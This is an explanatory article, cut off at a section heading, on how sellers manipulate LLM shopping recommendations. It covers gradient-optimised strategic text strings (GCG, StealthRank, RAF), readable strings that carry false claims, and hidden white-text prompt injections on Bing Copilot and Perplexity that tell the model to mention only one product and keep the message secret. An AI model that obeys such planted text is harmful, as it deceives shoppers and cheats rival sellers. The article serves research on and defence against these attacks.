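# Manipulating AI product recommendations with adversarial text, and how this differs from ordinary content optimisation

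## How a language model chooses products to recommend

Shopping assistants and AI search engines answer a question such as "which coffee machine should I buy?" with a short written list instead of a page of links. A large language model (LLM) writes the list one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on the text that comes before. Much of that earlier text comes from sellers' product descriptions, shop pages and data feeds, so a seller who changes it can change the recommendation. The change may be an honest improvement, such as adding a missing price, or it may be a command to the model hidden in a product description, an invented review, or a string of odd characters that an algorithm selected because it moves the product to the top of the list.

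A service of this kind, called a generative engine, retrieves pages or listings and has an LLM write the answer from them. Two lines of research study how sellers influence these engines. One comes from computer security and treats crafted text as an attack. The other studies generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of changing content so that generative engines cite, use or recommend it more. The name dates from a 2023 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues. In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, Martinez (2026) points out that attacks and GEO both work through the same channel, the text that the engine reads.

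### Search engine optimisation before language models

Sellers have competed for places in search results since the 1990s. Early engines ranked a page largely by the words on it, so site owners repeated popular search terms, sometimes in white text on a white background so that only the engine would detect them. Google, founded in 1998, gave weight to links from other sites, and people began trading links. Search companies responded by publishing guidelines and imposing penalties. Google's Penguin update of 2012 demoted pages that stuffed keywords or took part in link schemes. Most search engine optimisation (SEO) is more routine. Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, list its main concerns as content, choice of keywords, site architecture and the quality of incoming links.

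In search, "white-hat" describes optimisation that platforms accept, and "black-hat" describes optimisation that they forbid. *SAGEO Arena* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) applies both terms to generative engines but defines them by technique instead of platform rules. Black-hat covers adversarial methods that inject malicious content, and white-hat covers the cooperative editing of a page. The old and new definitions can classify the same text differently. For example, a smooth, readable rewrite that invents a test result looks white-hat by technique, but a platform that bans deceptive content would reject it. Martinez, who judges a text by whether the facts stay true and whether it hides commands, would also reject it.

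### From the question to the candidate set

Suppose a shopper asks for an affordable coffee machine for a small kitchen, and a small manufacturer hopes the answer will include its machine.

The engine may not search the web at all. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, put consumer questions in German to four engines from Swiss servers, and 57.8% of the ChatGPT runs had no citations. They attribute this to ChatGPT searching the web only for certain queries. The share is probably lower for outright shopping requests, because their questions included some that a model can answer unaided, such as the difference between a notebook and a laptop. Without a search, the answer depends on what the model learned in training, so a manufacturer's new listing cannot affect it. Even when ChatGPT does search, it still draws on that earlier knowledge. OpenAI's help page *Shopping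 with ChatGPT Search* lists, among the inputs to product selection, the response that ChatGPT generates before it looks at any search results.

When the engine does search, it rarely uses the shopper's exact words. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the data stream behind ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions, each run 20 times. With GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, no observed search query matched the user's question exactly, and about 70% of GPT-5.5 Instant's runs on Chinese questions searched only in English. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google documents a similar practice called query fan-out, in which it may run several related searches to produce an AI answer to one question. A manufacturer who tailors a page to shoppers' phrasing may therefore be matching words that never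 reach the search index.

Retrieval and reranking come next. Kim and colleagues write the whole process as one nested formula:

answer = G(q, F(q, R(q, D)))

For each query, a retriever picks candidate documents from a collection, a reranker ranks them by relevance, and a generator writes the answer from the highest-ranked ones. In Kim and colleagues' test bed of 171,003 web documents, the retriever was BM25, a long-established formula that scores a page by the query words it contains. The reranker was a small LLM that compared the query with each passage, and the generator was GPT-5-mini, which received only the ten best candidates. Of the documents that Kim and colleagues rewrote, 5.8% fell from tenth to eleventh place in the reranking, so the generator never received them.

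ChatGPT similarly cites only some of the candidate pages it finds. In Jiang and colleagues' traces, GPT-5.5 Instant averaged 1.45 search queries, about 23 main candidate pages and 6.5 cited pages per run. GPT-5.4 Thinking, tested on a smaller and different set of questions, made nearly 12 queries and found about 74 candidates, but cited only 7.8. These citation counts are generous because they include supporting pages attached to a reference, which the user may never see. The candidates also vary between runs. With GPT-5.5 Instant, 44.5% of the candidate addresses for a question appeared in only one of 20 runs.

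According to OpenAI, ChatGPT draws on web pages and also on structured data from outside providers, such as prices and descriptions. Merchants can apply to supply a product feed directly. ChatGPT may then simplify the titles and descriptions before the shopper sees them. A separate, slower mode reads product pages directly. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) describes it as a version of GPT-5 mini that is trained for shopping tasks and avoids low-quality or spammy sites, but gives no figures on how well it avoids them.

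The manufacturer controls very little of this process. It writes its product's title, description and specifications and sets the price, but it does not control the shopper's wording, the rewritten queries, the retriever, rivals' listings, the order of the candidates or the platform's instructions to the model. It can ask customers for honest reviews, but it can determine a review's verdict only by faking the review.

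### The prompt and the list

An LLM that orders candidate products for a query acts as a ranker, and it works from a single stretch of text that contains both the platform's instructions and the manufacturers' words. In Kumar and Lakkaraju's simple version, a system message first tells the assistant to return a numbered list of recommendations. Ten fictitious coffee machines follow, one per line, each with fields such as name, description, price, capacity and customer rating, and the shopper's request comes last. Engines that search through a tool use a different order, which *What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026) reproduced for six models: system message, question, call to the search tool, search results with their full text, and answer.

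The model then writes the list token by token. After writing the "1." that opens the list, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and these probabilities determine which product name follows. They depend on all the earlier text, including the manufacturer's description. A strategic text sequence, a string optimised to make an LLM recommend the product first, takes effect at this step.

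Nothing in this arrangement firmly separates instructions the model should follow from text it should only read. Special markers divide the prompt into the platform's part, the shopper's part and the search results, and developers train models to give the platform's part priority. But the markers are tokens too, and the priority is a tendency learned from examples. The model computes each new token from all the earlier ones by the same operations, wherever they came from. A programmer can make a database always treat a customer's name as a value and never as a command, but an LLM has no equivalent setting. When the model treats text in retrieved material as an instruction, that text is called a prompt injection. Training can make this less likely but cannot rule it out.

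Sellers would keep much of their influence even if the model perfectly separated instructions from information. To compare coffee machines, the model has to use their descriptions, and a claim such as "ideal for small kitchens" can change a machine's ranking whether or not it is true. OpenAI states that it does not verify the reviews and ratings that ChatGPT displays.

### Why the order of the candidates matters

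A prompt must list products in some arbitrary order, and how the model processes each one depends on what came before it. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) gave three small open models the same 25 films or books in 20 different orders. They took the rankings from the models' token probabilities, so random sampling did not affect them. Agreement between the rankings averaged between 0.58 and 0.70, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

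First place is often the best position, but in one of those three models early candidates reached the top five less often than late ones. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) used a mock shop with eight products, shuffled at random, in two rows of four. All three models it tested favoured the top row. Claude Sonnet 4 was an estimated 3.4 times as likely to choose a product there as the identical product directly below it, while for Gemini 2.5 Flash the ratio was about 1.4. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the last two. Telling the model to ignore position did not remove the effect, and neither did replacing the page with a plain data list. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash had moved its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a seller or platform that learns one model's position preferences may have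 to learn them again after the next release.

The apparent size of the order effect depends heavily on what researchers count. Vishwakarma and colleagues, who work for the marketing software company Sprinklr, gave each model two sources and recorded which one the answer cited first. The source listed first won almost every time, with odds of at least 1,795 to 1 in every model, but an answer that simply works through its sources in order would produce the same figure without preferring either. Counting can also hide the effect. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo made models choose between two matched products and found that the models picked the first one too often. If each product is listed first in half the trials, though, this bias averages out to an even split between the products, and the model looks indifferent. By contrast, in a shopping test in *Is Your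 LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), manipulating position barely changed Gemini-3-pro's accuracy, which went from 92% to 94%.

Martinez nonetheless ranks position in the context and relevance to the query as the best-supported influences on citation. If an experimenter testing a seller's text always leaves the target product (the one someone is trying to move up in the recommendations) in the same slot, the experiment may measure the effect of the slot instead of the text. Shuffling the candidates on every trial deals with this.

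### Three probabilities multiplied

Most experiments on sellers' text begin after retrieval has already succeeded. Kumar and Lakkaraju say so openly: they assume that the engine has found the target's listing, since otherwise the seller could have no influence. How much an effect at this late stage is worth overall depends on the earlier ones. Martinez expresses the dependence as a product of three factors:

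Pr(answer cites page) = Pr(engine searches) × Pr(engine retrieves page, if it searches) × Pr(answer cites page, if the engine retrieved it)

In a hypothetical example, the engine runs a search to answer 60% of questions about coffee machines. It retrieves the small manufacturer's page in 5% of those searches and a famous brand's page in 80%. Once retrieved, either page has a 20% chance of being cited, and a rewrite raises that to 40%.

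| Case (invented numbers) | Searches | Retrieves | Cites | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small manufacturer, original page | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.0060 |
| Small manufacturer, rewritten page | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.0120 |
| Same rewrite, but retrieval suffers | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.0048 |
| Famous brand, original page | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.0960 |
| Famous brand, rewritten page | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.1920 |

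The rewrite doubles citations for both firms, but out of 1,000 shoppers, it brings the brand 96 more citations and the small manufacturer six. If the rewrite also drops words that the retriever was matching, so that the manufacturer's retrieval rate falls from 5% to 2%, the manufacturer gets fewer citations than before, despite the improvement at the last stage.

Kim and colleagues observed that last case when they applied ten rewriting methods to the body text of pages and ran the full pipeline again. On average, the share of pages in the retriever's top twenty fell by 9% and the share that the answer cited fell by 6%. The share in the reranker's top ten fell by 16%, but it could not have risen, because they had picked pages that were already in the top ten.

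Mehri and colleagues show that the multiplication in this identity is valid only if the engine never cites a page it did not retrieve. Outsiders cannot verify this, because the source lists that Mehri and colleagues captured from public engines appeared to be generated with the answer and did not show which pages the engine had retrieved but left out. They run a company that sells visibility tracking, so this admission does not favour their own product. The same caution applies to candidate counts taken from ChatGPT's data stream.

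An answer can also cite a page without recommending the product it describes. For example, it can cite a manufacturer's page for a fact about water tanks and recommend a rival's machine. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, found that answers built on the same search query and the same cited sites could list different items. They conclude that a study of optimisation should measure the list itself.

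### Access, perplexity and promotion success

How a seller can craft text depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, they have the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how swapping a token in the listing would change the probability of a chosen output. With black-box access, they can only submit inputs and see outputs, so they must find effective wording by trial and error. Kumar and Lakkaraju had white-box access to Llama-2, whose weights Meta had released. A seller trying to influence a commercial assistant has black-box access at best, and in a more limited form than most experimenters mean by the term, because the seller cannot set the rest of the prompt.

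Strings that come out of a gradient search often look like gibberish, and perplexity puts a number on that. It measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens, one takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token, averages over the N tokens, reverses the sign and exponentiates:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token, given the tokens before it))

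A text's perplexity is 10 if the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, and 1,000 if it gives every token a probability of one in a thousand. Fluent prose scores low and garbled strings score high, so perplexity is an obvious basis for a filter. But it measures only how predictable the wording is, so the filter would not catch false claims written in fluent prose.

Researchers score the outcome by promotion success rate (PSR@k), the share of trials in which the target product ranks among the first k. If a target ranks first in 90 of 200 trials and in the top three in 150, its PSR@1 is 45% and its PSR@3 is 75%. Kim and colleagues use the same calculation for the retrieval and reranking stages but call it hit rate. PSR@k means little without a baseline, since randomly ordering ten candidates would already give a PSR@3 of 30%.

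Establishing the baseline takes repeated runs. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues collected 60,000 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026, and two runs of the same prompt put different items first 32% of the time. Where two items competed closely for first place, eight runs identified the more frequent winner only about half the time. If the manufacturer's machine ranks second in one run before a rewrite and first in one run after it, that is weak evidence that the new text had any effect.

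## Optimised strings in a product listing: the coffee machine experiment

In 2024, Kumar and Lakkaraju tested whether adding a strategic text sequence (STS) to a coffee machine's listing could move the machine to the top of an LLM's recommendations, without any change to its price or description. A program finds the string by search, and a person reading the listing would probably mistake it for a data error. In their sample prompt, the string follows an ordinary phrase in the "Ideal For" field and consists of word fragments, punctuation and bits of markup.

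Kumar and Lakkaraju had Llama-2 rank ten fictitious coffee machines for a shopper who always asked for an affordable one, a request that makes the recommendations easy to check against the prices. Their first target product was the $199 ColdBrew Master, which Llama-2 almost never recommended. Expecting the objection that few people on a budget would buy it even if it ranked first, they also tested the $89 QuickBrew Express, which Llama-2 usually ranked second.

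### How the search finds a string

The search needs a score that goes down when the string gets better. Kumar and Lakkaraju used the cross-entropy loss of a desired answer, one that begins "1. [target product name]". If y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of that opening, and s is the string in the listing, then:

loss(s) = −Σ log p(yⱼ | prompt containing s, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

The loss is zero when the model is certain to write the desired opening, and it rises as the opening becomes less likely.

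Suppose, with invented numbers, the opening splits into the four tokens "1.", "Cold", "Brew" and "Master", and Llama-2 gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.02, 0.95 and 0.98. The loss is then 0.11 + 3.91 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 4.09, which corresponds to a 1.7% chance of the whole opening. Nearly all of the loss comes from "Cold", the token that determines which product is named. The rest of the name is very likely once "Cold" has been generated, so in this example the search mainly has to raise the probability of "Cold".

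Trying every change would take far too long. With Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 30-token string allows 960,000 replacements of a single token, and the model would have to process the prompt again for each. Kumar and Lakkaraju therefore used an algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse. Zou and colleagues searched for strings that made a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is" more likely, and Kumar and Lakkaraju replaced that opening with the start of a product list.

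The string starts as a row of asterisks. At each step, GCG computes the gradient of the loss for every token in the string, which gives a rough estimate of how the loss would change if another token from the vocabulary replaced it. GCG shortlists the replacements with the lowest estimated loss at each position, then randomly draws a batch of candidates from the shortlists, each with one token replaced. It then runs the model on each candidate to compute the actual loss and keeps the candidate with the lowest loss.

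The exact scoring is necessary because the forecasts are poor. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but replacing a token is a large change. In the invented example below, the string has three tokens, the loss is 4.09 and the batch contains four candidates.

| Candidate replacement (invented numbers) | Forecast change in loss | True loss | Chance of the desired opening |
|---|---|---|---|
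| Token A in position 1 | −1.8 | 4.31 | 1.3% |
| Token B in position 2 | −1.2 | 2.90 | 5.5% |
| Token C in position 3 | −0.9 | 3.51 | 3.0% |
| Token D in position 3 | −0.7 | 3.95 | 1.9% |

Token A has the best forecast but makes the string slightly worse. The program keeps token B, which raises the chance of the desired opening from 1.7% to 5.5%, and the next step starts from there. GCG accepts the best candidate in the batch even if it is worse than the current string, so progress is uneven. Because the loss has no term for grammar, meaning or truth, the search ends up with whatever tokens work.

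### From unlisted to first place

The ColdBrew Master went from unlisted to first within 100 iterations. Kumar and Lakkaraju ran the search for 2,000 iterations, then had Llama-2 answer the question 200 times with the finished string and 200 times without it. They ranked products by where each name first appeared in the answer and placed unlisted products last. With the string, the ColdBrew Master came first in most answers.

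In the paper's sample answer, Llama-2 put the $199 ColdBrew Master first, a $59 machine second and a $349 machine third, and left out the $29 French press. The answer gave affordability as the reason for the ranking and described the ColdBrew Master as "relatively inexpensive". Nothing in the loss rewarded this explanation, which Llama-2 generated to fit the list it had just written. The answer also opened with a greeting instead of the "1." the search had targeted, so the string's effect did not depend on the model reproducing the desired opening exactly.

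The QuickBrew Express, which had never ranked first without the string, took longer. Its rank got worse for a few iterations before it improved, and it settled in first place by about the thousandth.

So far the ten products had appeared in the same order in every prompt, during both the search and the test, which a seller cannot count on. Kumar and Lakkaraju therefore repeated the 200 evaluations with a new random order each time, comparing the target's rank with and without the string. For the ColdBrew Master, the string improved the rank in about 40% of runs, left it unchanged in about 60% and worsened it in a tiny fraction. Llama-2 hardly ever listed this machine without the string, so in most of the unchanged runs it presumably stayed off the list.

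For the QuickBrew Express, the string lowered the rank about as often as it raised it, so the seller gained nothing on balance. This result is more informative than the one for the ColdBrew Master, which was already off the list and so could hardly have revealed a harmful string. The QuickBrew Express was in second place and could move either way. However, we would expect a roughly even split between gains and losses even if the string had no effect, because a model's answers vary from run to run.

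### Why shuffling during the search helps

Kumar and Lakkaraju then changed the search to put the products in a new random order at every iteration. The resulting strings helped both machines far more often under shuffled testing and seldom did harm. The paper shows the improvement in charts but does not state percentages.

Ten products can stand in 3,628,800 different orders. A search that uses only one of them fits the string to the accidents of that order, such as which product comes just before the target and how much text separates the string from the shopper's question. Two invented strings, tested on three orders, show the difference:

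| Chance of the desired opening (invented numbers) | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String P | 95% | 5% | 5% | 2.01 |
| String Q | 70% | 70% | 60% | 0.41 |

A search on order 1 alone would choose P, but Q is much better on average over all three orders. The shuffled search never computes this average, because each iteration uses a single order. It still tends to keep tokens that help in most orders and replace those that help in only one, since they give no advantage when the order changes. Training on varied examples keeps a model from memorising them for the same reason.

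Shuffling removes only the dependence on order. The search and the test still used the same nine rival products, system message, question and model. A real seller knows the question only roughly and does not know the platform's instructions to the model.

### Is it "more benign" than jailbreaking?

Kumar and Lakkaraju say they repurposed jailbreaking algorithms for "more benign objectives", and they describe a seller's use of such strings as not malicious in intent. The objectives are more benign if the comparison is between worst outcomes, since a poor choice of coffee machine does less damage than instructions for making a bomb, the example Zou and colleagues use.

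Someone who types a jailbreak into a chatbot usually wants the text that comes back, but the shopper in the coffee machine experiment does not know about the string and receives advice that serves the seller while appearing to serve the request. Rival sellers also lose their places in the recommendations. Kumar and Lakkaraju acknowledge much of this in their conclusion, where they warn of "an unfair advantage" for businesses that exploit such weaknesses and call for safeguards.

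A seller's good intentions would not make the string more like advertising, either. An advertisement gives the buyer a reason to choose the product, even if the reason is bad or false. An optimised string of this kind makes no claim about the machine, so its success does not depend on the machine's quality. The same procedure worked for a $199 machine that did not suit the request and for the $89 QuickBrew Express, whose maker could be defended on the grounds that it suited the request reasonably well.

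### What the experiment leaves open

The catalogue was invented, so Llama-2 had learned nothing about the brands in training. With real products, a string would have to compete with whatever the model had already learned about well-known makers. Kumar and Lakkaraju also took retrieval for granted, and they compared listings containing the optimised string only with listings containing no string. A third group, with random tokens of the same length, would have shown how much of the effect came from the optimisation and how much from the mere presence of strange text.

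Kumar and Lakkaraju did not test whether such strings would work on commercial models, which was the largest open question in 2024. They cited Zou and colleagues, whose jailbreaking strings, optimised on small open models, had success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Claude. Those strings were each optimised against many requests and several models at once, a much more demanding search than one for a single product on a single model. Zou and colleagues also suspected that the GPT models were unusually easy targets because one of the open models, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

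In a later retest, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo but found little transfer to GPT-4, and none between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. These results don't carry over directly to shopping, because a jailbreak has to overcome a model's training to refuse, while a product string only has to change the model's choice among ten acceptable answers, which ought to be easier.

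### Making the string readable

A shopper may notice garbled text, and a perplexity filter can catch it. Two later methods, from teams that share a senior researcher, also optimise the text for readability.

In the first of these methods, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *StealthRank*, minimise a weighted sum:

total = 50 × ranking loss + 1 × fluency loss + 5 × banned-word penalty

The ranking loss is the same as Kumar and Lakkaraju's. The fluency loss is low when the model gives each token a high probability in its context, and the penalty discourages tell-tale words such as "top" and "recommend". The search adjusts a score for every vocabulary token at every position, rather than replacing whole tokens. It uses Langevin dynamics, in which each update changes all the scores along the gradient to lower the loss and adds some random noise to keep the search from getting stuck. After 2,000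 updates, it takes the highest-scoring token at each position.

Tang and colleagues tested StealthRank and STS on Kumar and Lakkaraju's products, with the order shuffled. On Llama-3.1-8B, they report an average rank of 1.46 for StealthRank and 3.50 for STS. The perplexity of the added text was 76 for StealthRank and about 2,450 for STS. Results were similar on three other small open models. The comparison put STS at some disadvantage, because in each STS iteration Tang and colleagues tried only 20 candidates, drawn from the shortlists for 30 positions.

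They also varied the weights in a smaller test on coffee machines:

| Version of StealthRank | Average rank | Perplexity | Texts with banned words |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 1.2 | 72 | 6% |
| Ranking term only | 1.6 | 60 | 62% |
| Extra weight on the banned-word penalty | 1.8 | 115 | 15% |
| Extra weight on fluency | 1.1 | 59 | 88% |

The differences in rank are small compared with the variation between trials. The clearer trade-off is between fluency and discretion. When the search is less constrained and can favour fluent text, it produces open promotion, and 88% of the texts contain a banned word. Excluding such words makes the prose worse. Even the balanced version reads like broken English in the examples that Tang and colleagues print. The method is also brittle. In two of their cases, changing one token of the added text took the product from first place to not being mentioned.

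Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, trace part of StealthRank's trouble to its last step. The search optimises a blend of many possible tokens at each position, then replaces each blend with a single token, which may not have the same effect. Their own method, Rank Anything First (RAF), works only with actual tokens and writes the text from left to right, as a model would. At each position it shortlists 512 tokens by combining the gradient of the ranking loss with a readability score. It then computes the ranking and readability losses exactly for every token on the shortlist and picks one at random, with better tokens more likely to be chosen.

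The balance between the two aims shifts from word to word. RAF sets the weight on readability by the formula

weight = β × (H_max − H) / H_max

where H is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, a measure of how many continuations seem plausible, and H_max is the highest value that H could take. Xing and colleagues set β to 2. For Llama-3.1, with about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, H_max is about 11.8. After a phrase that all but dictates the next word (H = 1), the weight is 1.83. Where many words would read naturally (H = 6), it falls to 0.98. The search therefore pushes hardest for rank in places where an unexpected word is least conspicuous.

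Across books, cameras and coffee machines on four small open models, RAF brought the target product to an average rank between 2.36 and 5.33 in lists of ten. The readability term also improved the rank on Llama-3.1-8B. The full method averaged 3.69, while a version without the term averaged 5.01 and took several times as long to finish. Xing and colleagues suggest that without this term the shortlist changes so much from one step to the next that the search has difficulty converging. A version with only the readability term, which is a form of the control that the coffee machine experiment lacked, averaged 5.81, so fluent padding alone does not raise a product's rank.

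RAF has two typical failures. Sometimes it continues the description with text that reads well but doesn't improve the product's rank. At other times it gives different products nearly identical phrases, such as "stainless steel body", which a platform could find by looking for repeated text across listings.

A more serious problem is that readable optimised text can contain false claims. In one of Xing and colleagues' successful examples, RAF produced text crediting an invented novel with a Pulitzer Prize. Neither loss measures factual accuracy, and the mention of a prestigious award is both fluent and persuasive. Unlike a garbled string, which makes no claims, readable text can move a product up by giving a made-up reason to buy it, which looks more like false advertising than a software exploit.

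### Retests of the three methods

Xing and colleagues also retested STS and StealthRank, placing the products in random order and limiting every method to 30 added tokens. Both methods performed much worse than in the earlier tests. All the ranks below come from Llama-3.1-8B and lists of ten products, and lower is better.

| Test | RAF | StealthRank | STS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, all categories | not tested | 1.46 | 3.50 |
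| Xing and colleagues, books | 4.43 | 6.68 | 6.70 |
| Xing and colleagues, cameras | 3.37 | 5.20 | 6.83 |
| Xing and colleagues, coffee machines | 3.26 | 7.34 | 5.85 |

Xing and colleagues take 5.5 as the average rank without any added text, since that is the middle of a list of ten. Against that baseline, STS worsened the average rank in all twelve combinations of model and product type, and StealthRank did so in seven. But they inferred the baseline rather than measuring it. In their examples an unlisted product counts as rank 11, so whenever a model leaves products out, the true baseline is higher than 5.5. If it lists only seven of the ten, the average is 6.1. Many of the STS figures are therefore compatible with no effect.

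The gap between the two sets of StealthRank results has no settled explanation. Xing and colleagues write that the earlier tests always put the target at the end of the list, but Tang and colleagues say they placed it at random during evaluation. Part of the gap may come from how the text was selected. Tang and colleagues kept the text that achieved the best rank after each round, and because the target's rank varies widely during a StealthRank search, this can give a much better result than keeping the last text. In one example from Xing and colleagues, the same book ranked seventh at the start, first after 299 iterations and ninth after 999.

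Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Bench*, isolated the effect of the test procedure by holding the text fixed. This team, too, includes the senior researcher behind StealthRank and RAF, so it had no obvious motive to make them look weak. It measured the places gained as a share of the greatest possible gain:

normalised gain = (rank before − rank after) / (length of list − 1)

StealthRank's texts scored 0.25 under the method's own evaluation script, or a little over two places in a list of ten. Under a common script, the same texts on the same model scored 0.05, or about half a place. The common script listed the products in another format, worded the request differently, used the chat markers that Llama-3.1 expects instead of those for Llama-2, and took the median rank over ten random orders. Nimase and colleagues did not vary these one at a time, so how much each one contributed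 to the drop is unknown.

They then used all three methods to generate new strings on Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on that same model, with a ranking prompt that the searches had not used. STS gained 0.013, RAF 0.026 and StealthRank 0.031, all less than a third of a place in a list of ten. The STS figure covers only 30 target products, because the published code produced valid strings for just one of the five datasets. RAF did better on one large collection of shopping products, where it gained 0.18.

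This result is directly relevant to the coffee machine experiment, which used the same prompt for the search and the test. Even a seller with full access to the model's weights appears to lose most of the benefit if the platform words its instructions differently. Nimase and colleagues point out that searching over many prompts might recover some of it, much as shuffling did for product order, but they did not try this.

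### Strings on newer and closed models

Moving to a different model adds a further obstacle. On GPT-4o-mini, the strings that Nimase and colleagues had optimised on Llama-3.1-8B gained between −0.002 and 0.034. Xing and colleagues gave a November 2025 version of GPT-5.1 camera descriptions containing text optimised on the same Llama model. RAF's average rank worsened from 3.37 to 5.76, and StealthRank's from 5.20 to 5.95. They interpret this as partial effectiveness, but both ranks are worse than their own baseline of 5.5, and without a measurement of how GPT-5.1 ranks the unaltered cameras, it is impossible to tell whether the text helped. RAF did hold up well on three other small open models, with average ranks between 3.32 and 3.92, perhaps because readable text depends less on the quirks of one model.

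Research outside shopping supports this. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) used GCG to make AI agents carry out unauthorised actions, such as sending an email. It found that strings optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reported a conflicting result in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*. They tested 20-token strings on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3, using real products from Amazon's search results. They optimised the strings on Llama-3.1-8B, after showing it examples of the commercial model's rankings to imitate. The target product reached first place in roughly a third of trials on each model, much less often than with the persuasive arguments and invented reviews tested in the same study. Strings made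 with Kumar and Lakkaraju's method did about as well as those made with Jin and Zeng's. If these figures hold in general, garbled text can influence commercial models whose weights the seller has never seen.

The experiment's design makes it unclear how much of this effect came from the optimisation. Jin and colleagues always promoted the last product in the retrieved list. The four models largely kept to the order of retrieval, so this product never reached the top five without help, and anything that disrupted that order would count as a success. Two studies that shuffled the products, one by Xing and colleagues and one by Nimase and colleagues, found little or no gain on closed models. However, those studies also used different models, including GPT-5.1, which is newer than any of the four that Jin and colleagues tested. Repeating Jin and colleagues' experiment with shuffled products,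 and with random tokens as a control, would show how many of the first-place rankings were due to the optimised strings.

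## Hidden instructions on web pages: tests on Bing and Perplexity

Optimised strings exploit the quirks of a particular model, and most stop working when the model or the prompt changes. A plain-English instruction on a web page may work on many models, because developers train assistants to follow instructions, and a seller can write one without access to any model's weights. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested such text on two commercial search engines, Microsoft's Bing Copilot and Perplexity. They introduced the term "preference manipulation attack" for third-party text crafted to make an LLM favour the writer's product over competitors. The text is often a prompt injection, but it can also work without giving any instruction.

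### Fictitious cameras on a real website

Nestaas and colleagues created 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news stories on their laboratory's own web domain. Some contained an injection, written in tiny white text to hide it from human visitors. A typical injection imitated a message from the platform and told the model to mention only the camera on that page and to keep the message secret.

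These pages ranked too low for an ordinary search to find, so the researchers named the products and the website in their queries and asked the engine for a recommendation. This kept the fake cameras out of other people's search results, but few shoppers would phrase a request that way.

When the web pages for two invented cameras contained no injection, Bing recommended both cameras every time. When one page contained an injection, Bing recommended that camera about 2.5 times as often as the other. Bing was already recommending the attacker's camera every time, so the whole advantage came from Bing recommending the other camera less often.

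In a harder test, invented cameras competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended the real cameras 57.9% of the time. It recommended fake cameras 34.0% of the time without an injection and 59.4% with one, so a few words of hidden text were enough to match the well-known brands. In their 2025 conference version, Nestaas and colleagues label the two rates for fake cameras "before attack" and "after attack". But according to the appendix, both rates come from a chart in which fake cameras with and without injections seem to compete in the same answers. If so, 34.0% is the rate for the attacker's rivals. The attack may have lowered that rate, so the attacker's gain could be smaller than the 25-point difference between the two.

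In another test, the query did not name the manipulated page. The laboratory's main website and its page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, both ranked in the top five results for the laboratory's web address. Nestaas and colleagues added a footnote to the GitHub page claiming that the page was the only reliable source about the laboratory. They then asked three models on Perplexity for information about the laboratory. All 23 answers for which the model had read the GitHub page repeated the claim. Bing paraphrased it in all five runs. An injection can therefore work on a page that the engine finds for itself, although this test did not involve choosing a product.

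The same weakness affects plugins, outside services that an assistant can call after reading descriptions written by their makers. A news plugin with a manipulated description was up to 7.2 times as likely as its competitors to be chosen by the model. Calling the plugin the best source of news had no effect. One description that worked accused the makers of the other plugins of serious crimes. Nestaas and colleagues report that wild claims like this work even without an explicit instruction, but the example they print also tells the model which plugin to use.

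### Attacks from a third page

An injection can promote a product from a page other than the product's own. Nestaas and colleagues put one on an unrelated news page, telling Bing to report only stories from an invented newspaper. They counted the attack as a success when Bing cited that newspaper and no other. It succeeded in at most 25% of runs, compared with 95% to 100% for attacks placed on the product's own page.

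The rate was probably lower because the task was harder. When the injection targeted a single news story instead of every rival publisher, it succeeded about as often as the product attacks. Attacks from a third page also worked more often on Perplexity than on Bing.

In 80% of the successful attacks, Bing did not mention the page that contained the injection. A seller who benefits could therefore deny involvement, and a victim who inspected both products' pages would find nothing wrong.

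The third page does not need to rank well either. In a test with general-interest questions, Nestaas and colleagues found that half of Bing Copilot's searches included at least one page ranked below tenth place in the ordinary results. In the newspaper test, the injection worked best on the last page that Bing read.

### Why an echo of the question can work

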